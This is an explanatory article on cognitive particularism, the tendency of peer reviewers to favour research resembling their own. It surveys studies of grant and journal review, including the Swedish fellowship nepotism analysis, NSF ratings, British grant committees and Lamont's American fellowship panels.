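# Cognitive particularism: do peer reviewers favour research that resembles their own?

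## How reviewers judge research, and four reasons they might favour work like their own

Cognitive particularism is the tendency of expert reviewers to judge research by the standards of their own discipline or school of thought, and so to favour work that resembles their own. The sociologists Travis and Collins introduced the term in 1991, in an account of British grant committees they had observed. The tendency matters because peer review determines most of what gets funded and published. By one estimate, it allocates more than 95 per cent of the money in British medical research. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) reviewed 105 papers on how well grant review works in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* They concluded that good studies consistently show reviewers favouring people they have ties to, but have conflicting results on cognitive particularism.

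### From proposal to decision

A researcher who wants a grant writes a proposal, and the funder sends it to other researchers who know the field. These reviewers score it, usually on several criteria. At many funders, a peer review panel (a group of researchers who score or rank the proposals) then meets to discuss them, and the funder pays for as many of the top proposals as its budget allows. Guthrie and colleagues cite one study in which the discussion changed the outcome for only about one application in ten, and another in which the share was a little higher. At a journal, an editor asks a few reviewers to read a finished manuscript and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. These reviewers can see the results, whereas a grant panel has to guess how the research will turn out.

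The Swedish Medical Research Council's scoring method is public because two scientists went to court for the score sheets. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) describes how the council scored applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. One of 11 committees assessed each applicant. Five reviewers each gave a mark from 0 to 4 for scientific competence, for the relevance of the proposal and for its methodology. The council multiplied each reviewer's three marks to get a score between 0 and 64, then ranked the applicants within each committee by the average of their five scores. The council's board then made the awards, usually to the top one, two or three applicants on each list. In 1995, 114 applicants competed for 20 fellowships.

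### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers of the same proposal often disagree. The usual measure is a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) surveyed earlier work in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* and put the typical range at 0.10 to 0.40. At the US National Science Foundation, for instance, it ranged from 0.18 for proposals in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics. Guthrie and colleagues found values near 0.2 for the sciences, the humanities and medicine, though two of the studies they cite reported much closer agreement.

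The reliability of one reviewer's score is the share of variance that comes from differences between proposals. It equals *B* / (*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance between proposals and *W* is the variance among reviewers of the same proposal. At a reliability of 0.2, four fifths of the variance in individual scores comes from reviewers differing over the same proposal. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimated that *W* was 4.21 times *B* in the latest round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, which makes the reliability 1 / 5.21, or 0.19. They then simulated the conference, with about three reviews per paper and places for the top 32 per cent. When they reran the simulation with new reviewers, 47 per cent of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with the 32 per cent expected if papers were chosen at random.

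Averaging reviewers' scores can make a panel fairly consistent even when its individual members are not. The mean of *k* scores, each with reliability *r*, has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so five reviewers at 0.25 give an average with a reliability of about 0.63. The Swedish data are consistent with this. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found 26 proposals from 1994 that two of the council's panels had both scored, and the panels' scores correlated at 0.62. With so few proposals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

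Low agreement between reviewers is poor evidence of bias, because they may weigh the criteria differently or the proposals may be hard to tell apart. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same ICLR paper came to disagree slightly less, but reliability still fell because the papers had become closer in quality. High agreement doesn't prove fairness either, because reviewers may share a preference. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' scores have in common, and scores alone allow for little else. If everyone in the reviewer pool (the people from whom a field or funder draws its reviewers) belonged to one school of thought, this definition would count their shared preference as quality.

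### Two ways to favour one's own

The sociologist Robert Merton held that scientists should judge research on its content, regardless of who produced it, a norm he called universalism. Reviewers breach this norm, which is called particularism, when they judge work by some tie or likeness between themselves and the author instead of by its merit. *Bias in peer review* (Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2013) points out that any talk of bias assumes an ideal of how review should work, and in most of this research that ideal is universalism.

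Suppose a biologist believes that homing pigeons find their way mainly by smell, while a rival camp credits a magnetic sense. She receives two proposals to review, one from a friend in her department who belongs to the magnetic camp and one from a stranger abroad who wants to test a new prediction of the smell theory. If she raises the friend's score out of friendship, that is institutional particularism, popularly called the old boys' network, which means favouring people from one's own institution, a prestigious institution or one's personal circle. If she raises the stranger's score because the proposal starts from the theory she thinks is right, that is cognitive particularism. Conflict-of-interest rules would normally stop her from scoring the friend's proposal but not the stranger's.

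### What a tie was worth in Sweden

Institutional particularism is easier to measure than cognitive particularism because funders record who is affiliated with whom. Wennerås and Wold compared the Swedish applicants' competence marks with their publication records, using a regression to hold sex, field, university, committee and several other factors constant. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale than equally productive applicants of the same sex without one.

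An applicant needed 67 extra "impact points" to earn 0.22 points by publishing. One impact point stands for one paper in a journal whose papers average one citation a year, and the average applicant had 40 in all. The bonus looks so large partly because the committees gave little credit for publications, about 0.003 points per impact point. Once the council multiplied the marks for its three criteria, 0.22 points would add roughly 1.4 to the final score of an applicant with middling marks on the other two. Final scores averaged 13.8 for women and 17.0 for men. The estimate of 67 impact points is also imprecise. It rests on about fourteen applicants with a tie, roughly one in eight, and its confidence interval runs from 29 to 105.

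The council did not let members score applicants they had ties to, so the bonus for these applicants came from the rest of the committee. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the supposedly neutral members were making up for their colleague's absence.

A replication with newer applicants to the same council, which Teplitskiy and colleagues cite, found that a tie brought a bonus of 15 per cent of the score. Sandström and Hällsten (2020) later corrected part of that study. In *Correction to: Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, they wrote that they had misread the interaction effects (the terms in a regression that let one trait's influence depend on another) and had therefore overestimated gender inequality. The error they named concerns gender, but the 15 per cent figure came from the same analysis, so it deserves a little caution. *Does cronyism affect grant application success?* reports a similar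 general pattern: sharing a current or future institution with a panelist significantly raised an applicant's chance of funding, by amounts that differed between disciplines and countries.

Friendship is only one possible explanation for these results. An applicant from a committee member's department may have been doing the kind of research that the whole committee valued. The members may also have known things about the applicant that publication counts don't show.

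### Four explanations for a high score

Teplitskiy and colleagues distinguish three sources of favouritism: personal favour, vague criteria and schools of thought. They went on to test their ideas on neuroscience manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE*. A fourth possible reason, more flattering to reviewers, is that they know the subject better.

**Personal favour.** A reviewer may want to help a former student, or a collaborator who could return the favour. This breaks a norm and risks her reputation, so she would probably do it mostly when the prize is scarce and she has something to gain. She would favour only people in her own circle, and only when she can tell who the author is. Trials of anonymous review have given inconsistent results, and even small effects have been hard to establish. That counts somewhat against personal favour, though reviewers who guess the author's name would also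 make an effect harder to detect.

**Vague criteria.** Funders ask whether a project is "significant" or "original" and let reviewers decide what the words mean. A test of the smell theory is obviously significant to the pigeon biologist because it bears on the question she has spent her career on. She would feel this about a stranger's proposal too, so the bonus should extend beyond her circle and shrink gradually as authors' tastes grow less like hers. It should also be smaller when reviewers judge only whether the science is sound, and reviewers should agree more about soundness than about significance. But Teplitskiy and colleagues report that in studies where reviewers scored the two separately, they agreed no more about methods than about significance.

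**Shared views on what is valid science.** Our biologist may think that fixing magnets to a pigeon's head proves nothing, because the handling upsets the bird. She will then sincerely mark the magnetic camp's experiments as unsound. This kind of preference should persist when reviewers score only soundness and when there is no scarce prize to award. It should extend to strangers of her own school, and she should give rivals low marks even when they work on her exact subject. Guthrie and colleagues cite a result that is at least compatible with this explanation, in which reliability dropped to 0.12 on a panel that mixed people from research, professional practice and policy. Different ideas of validity would produce such a drop, but so would different readings of "significance".

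One possible reason is **better knowledge**. A specialist can see that a dull-looking control experiment solves an old problem, or that a clever design already failed ten years ago. Her marks for work close to her own should therefore be higher for strong proposals and lower for weak ones, and they should predict later results better than an outsider's marks do. Knowledge alone would not make her marks higher across the board than an outsider's, unless outsiders mark down whatever they cannot understand. Some of the studies that Guthrie and colleagues cite found reviewers harsher in their own area, which fits knowledge much better than it fits favouritism.

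There is also some evidence that reviewers who know a subject agree more about its papers. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports that at ICLR in 2023 the correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.24 among those with little confidence in their own judgment to 0.49 among the most confident, who made up a tenth of the total. Arbuzov and colleagues found a smaller gap in the first-round ratings from the same year, equivalent to correlations of about 0.27 for confident pairs and 0.20 for the rest. But two confident reviewers may well have trained in the same school, in which case their agreement would reflect that training as much as the paper itself.

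### Why the explanations are hard to separate

If a like-minded reviewer gives a proposal 3 and a less like-minded one gives it 2, at least one of them has misjudged it, but we can't tell which from the scores. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, stresses that this is true of finished papers as well as proposals. Reviewers rarely rerun an experiment. They judge whether it looks rigorous and plausible given what is already known in the field. It may take years to find out whether it was right or important.

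Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript avoids part of the problem. *Lack of peer reviewer diversity advantages scientists from wealthier countries* does this with 204,718 submissions to physics and other technical journals to test for homophily, a preference for what resembles oneself. Reviewers from the corresponding author's country were 4.78 percentage points more likely to give a positive review than other reviewers of the same manuscript. Editors sending better papers to the author's compatriots can't explain this gap, because both groups reviewed the same manuscripts. The comparison doesn't show whether compatriots were too generous or foreign reviewers too harsh. It also doesn't separate the possible explanations for the gap, because compatriots are more likely both to know the author and to have had the same training.

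That second difficulty affects the whole subject, because scientists tend to work with people who think as they do. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of biomedical publications in which similar preferences in method were the best predictor of who collaborated with whom. A co-author is therefore likely to be a friend, an ally and an expert on the subject at once, and a rule that excludes co-authors from reviewing removes all three. The useful cases are those where an author is only some of these things to the reviewer, such as a stranger from the reviewer's own school of thought or a rival who studies the same topic.

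### Likeness of topic, of method and of school

Research can resemble a reviewer's own in its topic (how pigeons get home), its method (following the birds with satellite tags) or its school, meaning the side it takes on the questions that divide the field. Suppose our biologist reviews a proposal from the magnetic camp to track pigeons with the same tags she uses. It matches her work in topic and method, but it may be the proposal she likes least. She may much prefer one about how petrels find their nests by smell, which has a different topic but fits her school.

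Measures of similarity pick up these likenesses unevenly. Intellectual distance, which is how little a reviewer's expertise overlaps with the subject of the work under review, mostly captures topic. Co-authorship mixes topic, method and school with personal acquaintance. Better knowledge should come mainly with a shared topic and method, and similar views on validity with a shared school, so a reviewer could be hard on work on her own topic and lenient towards work from her own school without being inconsistent. This may explain some of the contradiction that Guthrie and colleagues found, because the studies they cite that report favouritism towards a reviewer's own school did not measure the same likeness as those that report harsher marks in her own area.

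## British grant committees: Travis and Collins name the problem

The term "cognitive particularism" came late in a long dispute about favouritism between friends in peer review. In 1975 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on how the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, chose its grants. Representative John Conlan of Arizona complained of an "incestuous 'buddy system'" in which NSF programme managers relied on trusted friends, who then recommended their own friends as reviewers. GAO's *University Funding* (1987), a fact sheet by the auditors of the US Congress, cites a survey of about 4,100 scientists in which 63 per cent agreed that getting a grant depends on "who you know", though 86 per cent still favoured peer review.

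### Looking for old boys by department

Stephen Cole, Leonard Rubin and Jonathan Cole tested the charge for the National Academy of Sciences. The NSF paid for the work, but the researchers wrote that they had complete autonomy. Their first results appeared in *Scientific American* in October 1977, and the National Science Board (1977), the NSF's governing body, reprinted the article in a report to Congress. The study covered ten programmes in basic research, including algebra, ecology, economics and solid-state physics, and 1,200 applicants from the 1975 fiscal year, about half of whom won grants. Each programme's director sent proposals by post to several reviewers, who rated them from excellent to poor. The director then decided which to fund, usually in line with the ratings. Grants went to 92 per cent of applicants with high average ratings and 10 per cent of those with low ones.

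Cole and colleagues sorted applicants and reviewers by the prestige of their departments and put the ratings from every field on a common scale, which gave them 3,769 ratings to compare. Applicants from top departments received slightly better ratings, and reviewers from top departments were slightly more lenient. An old boys' network should give these applicants an extra advantage with these reviewers, but there was none overall. In the 83 cases where both came from top departments, the average rating was 0.05 standard deviations above the mean, lower than reviewers from other departments gave applicants from top departments. Only one of the ten programmes showed detectable favouritism of this kind, and reviewers did not favour applicants from their own region either.

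Cole and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody had clearly defined "old boy". The term might mean a friend, someone of similar standing, or one of a set of "investigators with a common view of their field" who praise only work by people with similar views. Travis and Collins named that last meaning cognitive particularism fourteen years later. Cole and colleagues had no data on friendship. They thought they could test whether people of similar "intellectual background" favoured one another, but their measure was departmental prestige, which is a poor guide to what a department's members believe.

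Such a test can miss a lot of favouritism, as the example of the pigeon researchers shows. Suppose the smell camp and the magnetic camp each hold half the posts at every level of department, and every reviewer adds a point for her own camp and takes one off for the other. Among applicants from top departments, a reviewer at a top department reviews as many allies as rivals, so her bonuses and penalties cancel out. The same happens for every other pairing of departments. The comparison by prestige therefore shows no difference, even though every reviewer favours her own camp. It would detect the favouritism only if one camp dominated the top departments, so the NSF result does count against that combination.

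Cole and colleagues also reported a good deal of agreement among reviewers, which would be odd if rival camps were marking each other down. They measured agreement with the coefficient of variation, here the typical spread of the ratings on one proposal divided by the average rating. It ranged from 0.13 in economics to 0.30 in ecology. But this measure doesn't account for how much the proposals differ from each other. If nearly every proposal is rated "good" or "very good", the spread will be small next to the average even when reviewers can't tell one proposal from another. Reliability coefficients do account for those differences, and the low ones that Teplitskiy and colleagues list for the NSF are compatible with a lot of disagreement between camps.

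### Mitroff and Chubin's reply

Mitroff and Chubin (1993), in *Peer Review at the NSF*, a reprint of a 1979 article, objected mainly to how Cole and colleagues had interpreted their results. Nine measures of an applicant's standing and record, from the rank of the PhD department to recent citations, explained 11 per cent of the variance in ratings. Cole and colleagues welcomed this because it suggested that reviewers were judging the proposal rather than the applicant. Mitroff and Chubin pointed to the 89 per cent left unexplained. They argued that Cole and colleagues had shown that highly rated work gets funded but had never examined why reviewers rated it highly.

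Mitroff and Chubin wanted to know how far considerations about the person "coloured" reviewers' perceptions of quality, and they complained that the article had no data on this, for example from interviews. The complaint has some force, because Cole and colleagues had conducted 70 interviews and read the reviewers' comments on more than 250 proposals but published very little of that material. Since reviewers agreed about the best and worst proposals, Mitroff and Chubin suggested looking for bias in the middle of the ratings. Cole and colleagues had found that about half the applicants there were successful, so even a slight bias for or against an applicant could decide the outcome.

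Unexplained variance is not evidence of bias, however, because the 89 per cent includes every real difference in merit that an applicant's record does not predict, as well as reviewers' moods and chance. Averaging the ratings for each proposal, which removes some of the chance, raised the share explained by the nine measures to only 16 per cent. Mitroff and Chubin were also responding to a magazine article, because the full report came out while their reply was in press.

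Mitroff and Chubin proposed an experiment to test whether reviewers' personal or cognitive attributes affect their ratings. Psychologists had distinguished people who notice fine differences between individuals from people who see others as much alike. Researchers could give the same proposals to a group of each kind and compare the ratings. Until someone had tried this, Mitroff and Chubin wrote, nobody could use the NSF figures to deny that such attributes mattered. This cognitive style is a trait of temperament, and two members of the same school may well differ in it. But the design would test cognitive particularism directly if the groups came from rival schools instead.

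Mitroff had some reason to expect partisanship. He had interviewed 42 scientists who studied the rocks from the Apollo missions, and most of them believed that scientists should advocate for their own theories so that good ones were not abandoned too early. A reviewer who believes this will not think it wrong to favour her own side.

### What members said about the referees

Travis and Collins observed grant-awarding committees of the Science and Engineering Research Council, then a public funder of British science. Committee members have to give each other reasons, so Travis and Collins could hear reasoning that the NSF ratings could not provide. The members had reports from referees, the outside experts who had assessed each proposal, and had to decide how much weight to give each report.

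Teplitskiy and colleagues write that when the committees discussed physics grants, members thought it crucial to know which camp a referee belonged to before relying on the referee's report. One member said of a set of referees, "It's a club . . . it doesn't move with the times much." On another occasion, when all the reports on a proposal came from one camp, a member objected that the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked the organisers to get more reports.

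The members who spoke of a "club" and a "mutual admiration society" were talking about physicists who shared a view of physics, although the phrases sound like old boyism. A referee who shares the applicant's view may praise the work sincerely, but the committee learns less from that praise than from the same praise by someone who doesn't share it.

A simple calculation shows why the request for more reports made sense. Suppose each referee's score differs from the proposal's true merit by some error, and half the variance of that error comes from the outlook the camp shares. Averaging several reports from the camp reduces the other half, but the shared half stays however many of its members report. With *k* such reports, the variance of the average error is 1/2 + 1/(2*k*) times that of a single report, so five reports reduce it to 0.6 of the single-report figure. Two reports with independent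 errors would reduce it to 0.5, so the committee would learn more from two unconnected referees than from five in the same camp.

Travis and Collins called this pattern cognitive particularism, or "cognitive cronyism", to distinguish it from the institutional cronyism that earlier studies had looked for. Wang and Sandström (2014), in *Defining the Role of Cognitive Distance in the Peer Review Process*, credit them with both terms and quote their explanation that the pattern comes from the "cognitive structure of science", the boundaries within and between specialties and disciplines. Any field with serious disagreements would therefore have the problem, even if its members were all scrupulous and had never met.

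### Why friendship would hardly change science and schools would

Travis and Collins thought the existing debate had dwelt on the less interesting part of peer review. Old boyism can end people's careers, but they argued that it would have little effect on the overall direction of science. This follows if friendships have nothing to do with the content of the research. A committee member who helps a former student unfairly takes a grant away from a stranger, but if the stranger would have done much the same sort of research, science goes on roughly as before.

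Favouring one's own school of thought differs from favouring friends because it moves money from one kind of research to another. Suppose 100 pigeon researchers apply for 30 grants, 60 from the smell camp and 40 from the magnetic camp, and the two camps' proposals are equally good on average. Fair judges would give about 18 grants to the smell camp and 12 to the magnetic camp. If the judges favour their friends, and friends are equally common in both camps, different people win but the split is still about 18 to 12, however strongly the judges favour them.

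Now suppose the judges have no friends among the applicants but all belong to the smell camp, and they add half a standard deviation to the score of every proposal from their own side. (The size of the bonus is invented, and merit is assumed to follow a bell curve.) The split becomes about 22 to 8, so the magnetic camp loses a third of its grants. Its share could shrink further if young researchers join the camps in proportion to the grants each won in the previous round. If the next round's applicants divide that way, the magnetic camp gets about 5 grants in the second round and 3 in the third. A historian might then conclude that the theory had failed on its merits.

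The damage depends heavily on who the judges are, and partisan reviewers do little harm to the balance between schools when the reviewer pool is as mixed as the field. If six in ten judges come from the smell camp and four in ten from the magnetic camp, and each adds the same bonus for her own side, the preferences nearly cancel and the split is about 19 to 11. The National Science Board, which governs the NSF, had already partly recognised this. Its policy of March 1977, which it printed in the same report as the Cole article, told staff to consider an appropriate range of "viewpoints", skills and backgrounds when choosing reviewers.

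The argument's weak point is its assumption that friendship and research content are unrelated. Scientists tend to collaborate with people who share their methods, so a committee that favours friends will usually favour a type of research as well. Old boyism can therefore change the direction of science to the extent that circles of friends and schools of thought overlap. Favouring prestigious institutions may also change it. Mitroff and Chubin asked whether innovators were more common or less common at elite institutions, and nobody knew. If they were less common, a bonus for elite applicants would slow the whole field down even if no reviewer cared about theory.

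Public debate remained focused on old boys' networks for some time. In 1994 the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, published a large study of grant review at the NSF and two other agencies. Abate, in *What's the verdict on peer review?*, reports that the study found reviewers often knew the applicants and tended to score them higher than strangers. FYI headlined its 1994 summary of the same study *GAO Finds No "Old-Boys' Network" in Peer Review System*. Both accounts could be fair, because people still meant different things by "old boy". Meanwhile, more sociologists began to study how reviewers think about quality. In *Beyond blind faith*, Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006) studied American fellowship panels and broke with the older approach, quoting Travis and Collins's description of it.

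### The research most at risk

If preferences cancel only when the camps are in balance, research is most at risk when few reviewers share its approach. A school with a tenth of the researchers in a field can expect a tenth of the reviewers, which on a small committee often means none. Wang and Sandström note that a standing committee of six or seven members cannot represent every tradition in a field that has many. A journal editor is better placed because she can choose reviewers for each manuscript by looking at what it cites.

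This problem is worse for interdisciplinary research, which often sits on the boundary between disciplines, where suitable reviewers are hard to find. In the pigeon example, a physicist might propose to study navigation with methods that neither camp uses. On the evenly mixed panel, smell proposals get a bonus from six judges in ten and magnetic proposals from four in ten, but the physicist's proposal gets none. Balancing a panel protects the two camps from each other but doesn't help applicants outside both.

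Reviewers of contested research may also have a theory to defend. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, cite Travis and Collins for the idea that reviewers who want to protect an orthodox theory will look unfavourably on work that is close to their own and contradicts it. For example, if the magnetic camp proposed to repeat the smell camp's most famous experiment, the most knowledgeable referees would be the people who ran the original, who also have the most to lose from a different result.

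### How much the committees' remarks can prove

The observations show that committee members believed in camps and sometimes acted on that belief, but not how often referees favoured their own camp or by how much. Wang and Sandström criticise Travis and Collins for drawing no clear conclusion about how widespread cognitive cronyism is or how much damage it does. Travis and Collins give no count of the proposals that were funded or rejected because of camp loyalty, so their evidence cannot support any estimate of the effect on British physics. It does show that the idea describes something working scientists recognised, and that this is distinct from favouritism based on affiliation or friendship.

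Even the best remarks can be read in more than one way. The member who said that the club didn't move with the times may have been correcting for the referees' bias, or he may have been expressing his own, since rival schools tend to call each other behind the times. Someone who wants a proposal rejected also has good reason to call its admirers a clique. Praise from a single camp may still be correct, because a small specialty may contain everyone who understands the subject. The request for further referees is easier to defend than the remark about the club, because more referees can test the camp's opinion without anyone assuming that it is mistaken.

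That request is also evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory. If reviewers could judge work only from the viewpoint of their own school, no member would have noticed that all the reports came from the same one. At least some members knew who belonged to which school and used that knowledge to discount what they read. Bias among referees therefore doesn't necessarily affect the decision, and a study of referees' scores alone could overstate the harm.

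But a correction of this kind needs someone present who knows the referees' views and doesn't share them. If the whole committee had belonged to the mutual admiration society, nobody would have used the phrase. Everyone would have taken the shared assumptions for common sense, and an observer without training in physics would have had little reason to question them. Observation therefore tends to find the cases in which a panel is divided enough to catch the problem. It tends to miss those in which all the members share the same assumptions, which would do most to change the direction of science.

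### Turning schools into numbers

Later researchers tried to supply the missing size of the effect by measuring how alike applicants and reviewers are. One method starts from what they cite, on the assumption that people in the same tradition build on the same literature. For each pair, Wang and Sandström count how often applicant *a* and reviewer *b* have cited each work *i*, and compute

distance = 1 − Σ *c<sub>ai</sub>* *c<sub>bi</sub>* / (√Σ *c<sub>ai</sub>*² × √Σ *c<sub>bi</sub>*²).

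The distance is 1 if the two have no references in common and 0 if they cite the same works in the same proportions. A separate measure compares the topics in their titles and abstracts, but Wang and Sandström point out that topics alone would not show how far apart Keynesian and classical economists are.

Sandström's earlier work had given Travis and Collins some support. In a large Swedish grant scheme that began in 2005, the groups that missed out had better citation records than the winners but fewer connections to the reviewers. Cognitive particularism would produce this pattern, though the result was preliminary and citations are a rough guide to quality. Wang and Sandström then applied both measures to a 2013 competition in infection biology, in which nine of 57 proposals won. They concluded that distance from the reviewers might influence the outcome, but partly in the opposite direction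 to what they expected.

With nine winners, this could easily be chance. Some of the first-round referees came from industry and had no publications, so their distance from anyone was hard to measure. Wang and Sandström also reason that two people who cite the same literature but have never worked together are probably competitors. A short distance may therefore indicate either an ally or a rival. Boudreau and colleagues observe that Travis and Collins's account predicts generosity towards allies and severity towards rivals. If a study grouped allies and rivals together, the two effects could cancel out.

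## American fellowship panels: each discipline has its own idea of excellence

Citations can show that a reviewer and an applicant draw on the same literature, but not what the reviewer considers good research. Michèle Lamont, a sociologist at Harvard, asked reviewers about this. Her book *How Professors Think* (2009) and two papers she wrote with Joshua Guetzkow and Grégoire Mallard examine how fellowship panels in the humanities and social sciences choose their winners. The panelists came from many disciplines and meant different things by "excellent" and "original". A reviewer could therefore favour research like her own by applying the standards of her field, even if she wasn't helping a friend or defending a theory.

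### Twelve panels and 81 interviews

Lamont studied five prestigious American competitions over two years. The Social Science Research Council, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation ran three of them. A society of fellows at a leading university ran the fourth, and a foundation she does not name ran the fifth. Twelve multidisciplinary panels made the final decisions. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, point out that members of such panels share little specialist knowledge, so they often have to spell out their preferences about theory and method.

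The researchers conducted 81 interviews, 66 with panelists and 15 with panel chairs and programme officers (the funders' staff who run the competitions). They interviewed 49 panelists, 17 of them twice. Interviews lasted about 90 minutes and usually took place within days or weeks of the panel's meeting. The interviewer asked panelists what they had liked about the best proposals, why some early favourites had failed, and how their standards differed from those of other members. The researchers also observed three of the panels, but confidentiality made it hard to get access to more.

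At the ACLS, two scholars from the applicant's general field first read each proposal, and the council used their scores to eliminate about half. Panels of five or six people then read about 60 of the remaining proposals each and met to choose the winners. The interviews cover only this last stage. If the first readers favoured their own schools of thought, that affected which proposals reached the panels.

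Funders gave the panelists criteria but hardly any guidance on applying them. Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004) quote the ACLS list in *What is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* It covered the quality and clarity of the proposal, its significance, the plan of work and the applicant's chances of finishing. The council did not define "significance" or say how much it should count. Few panelists in any of the competitions showed much interest in the guidelines. In a column published in the same year as her book, Lamont called excellence "an empty vessel" that academics fill with whatever they choose, often whatever inspires them. If vague criteria lead reviewers to favour their own kind of work, reviewers on these panels had plenty of opportunity to do so.

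### Economists, historians and English scholars

The book's opening chapter, which HuffPost published as an excerpt, contrasts English with economics. Economists generally believe that excellence lies in the proposal itself, whereas English scholars tend to think it depends on who is reading. So when two judges disagree, an economist has reason to think one of them is mistaken, while an English scholar can accept that both have read the proposal well.

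Economists see their discipline as unified by mathematics. Historians also agree fairly well among themselves, but because of a shared sense of craftsmanship. English scholars told Lamont that their field was going through a "legitimation crisis", and political scientists described theirs as divided. Anthropologists worried about where their discipline ends and others begin, and philosophers claimed that only philosophers could judge philosophy.

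These differences seem to affect who gets funded. In Berkowitz's *Peering behind the curtain of peer review* (2009), Lamont said that history and economics tend to do better on mixed panels than the other four disciplines. It also helps history that the discipline is large and that historians write well about subjects outsiders can understand. English, anthropology and political science do worse because their members disagree about what is excellent. She called philosophy "a problem discipline" because its members don't accept outsiders' judgments.

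Agreement probably helps because the rest of the panel relies on the specialists. If two economists recommend a proposal, a musicologist has little reason to object, but if two English scholars disagree about one, she has to choose between them or move on to an easier case. Economists can therefore have an advantage even if their proposals are no better. But agreement wouldn't help every economist. A discipline can agree about quality because a single school dominates it, and an economist who rejected the mathematical approach would face specialists united against her.

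Lamont's account of economists fits the National Science Foundation figures, in which reviewers agreed more about economics proposals than about those in chemical dynamics. But the 49 panelists included only two economists and two philosophers, compared with 14 historians and seven English scholars, so Lamont's evidence about economics on these panels came from the two economists and their colleagues' opinions of them.

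### What counts as original

Panelists mentioned originality more than any other criterion, though only one of the five competitions listed it in its guidelines. Guetzkow and colleagues counted 240 mentions of originality, 212 of clarity and 103 of feasibility. Earlier sociologists, who mostly studied the natural sciences, had defined originality as the production of new findings or new theories. The panelists used the word much more broadly. Guetzkow and colleagues took the 217 mentions in which a panelist described something as original and sorted them by what was new about it.

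| What was new | Humanities (89 mentions) | History (61) | Social sciences (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33% | 43% | 18% |
| Data | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Theory | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Topic | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Method | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| Under-studied place or period | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Results | 3% | 7% | 3% |

A new approach means a new question or perspective on a familiar subject, such as a feminist reading of Albert Camus. Humanists and historians mentioned this most. Social scientists mentioned new methods most, and humanists hardly ever mentioned them. Panelists from different fields could also mean different things by the same word. "Data" generally meant sets of numbers to a social scientist, documents in an archive to a historian, and novels, paintings or musical scores to a humanist.

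Guetzkow and colleagues suggest that these preferences follow from how each group works. A literary scholar usually develops ideas by interpreting a text, so an unstudied text gives her new material. A social scientist is more likely to start from a question, such as why a welfare state grew, and a better method may settle that question. A proposal to read newly found letters in a conventional way would probably seem original to many humanists and routine to many social scientists.

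The percentages are shares of mentions, not of people, so talkative panelists count more. Guetzkow and colleagues tried to correct for this with regressions, which gave similar results. It is harder to separate what panelists liked from what they happened to read. Humanists may have praised new data partly because they read more proposals that contained it. The differences show which kinds of originality each group of disciplines values, but not that a particular humanist would mark down a new method.

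About 29 per cent of the statements were about something other than the proposals, such as the panelists' own research or their students' work. The mix of kinds of originality in these statements was very similar to the mix in statements about the proposals. Panelists as a group therefore praised in applicants much the same things that they valued in finished work, including their own. This could be because they preferred work like theirs, or because they had consistent standards and tried to live up to them.

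Disagreements about originality could easily become personal. In 99 of the 240 mentions of originality or its absence, panelists connected it with the applicant's character. They called original applicants courageous or independent, and unoriginal ones lazy or trendy. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the kind of novelty another discipline values might therefore see the applicant as a follower of fashion. One economist liked a proposal's topic but dismissed its cultural-studies jargon as "very faddish".

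However, some panelists also objected to proposals that too closely resembled established work. An English scholar had no patience with applicants who threw around the names and jargon of literary theory, which she knew well. A historian distrusted dissertations that looked like spin-offs of the adviser's research. A reviewer can therefore prefer her own kind of research and still dislike imitation, at least when she sees her own kind as original.

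### One proposal, four verdicts

Mallard and colleagues also looked at what panelists told them about theory and method. They found four epistemological styles, meaning preferred ways of building theories and proving claims. Reviewers with different styles disagree about what can justify a project and how the researcher should carry it out.

| Style | Good reasons for a project | Good methods |
|---|---|---|
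| Constructivist | Personal, political or social | Close study of a complex case |
| Comprehensive | Intellectual | Close study of a complex case |
| Positivist | Intellectual | Tests of general hypotheses |
| Utilitarian | Practical problems in the world | Tests of general hypotheses |

Suppose a doctoral student wants to find out why a pigeon-racing club has survived in a mining town decades after the mine closed. She grew up there, and her father raced pigeons. She plans to spend a year at the club and to discuss how her background affects what she sees.

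A constructivist would probably like this proposal best. Panelists who used this style wanted researchers to reflect on their own relation to what they studied. One English scholar praised an applicant for including her personal responses to sculptures, because they brought out something in the works. A constructivist would welcome the passages about the student's father, but would object if the student reduced the racers to survey answers or didn't care what their lives were like. Another English scholar criticised a proposal on women for that lack of care.

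The comprehensive style takes its name from Max Weber's idea of *Verstehen*, or understanding, so "comprehensive" here refers to understanding a subject rather than covering all of it. A panelist with this style would like the year at the club and the attention to detail, but she would want an intellectual reason for the project and would find the childhood memories irrelevant. She would also be wary of a grand theory of declining towns. A historian in the study wanted theory to stay in the background, and the only proposal he actively disliked was by someone who "really had nothing except the theory".

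A positivist would ask what the town is an example of. Perhaps clubs survive wherever miners have good pensions, or wherever land for pigeon lofts is cheap. The positivist would want the student to set out such rival explanations and say what evidence would prove hers wrong. One club can hardly provide that evidence, though a comparison of ten towns might. The positivist would also see little value in her reflections on her father. One political scientist said that research without a systematic method is just "a personal expression".

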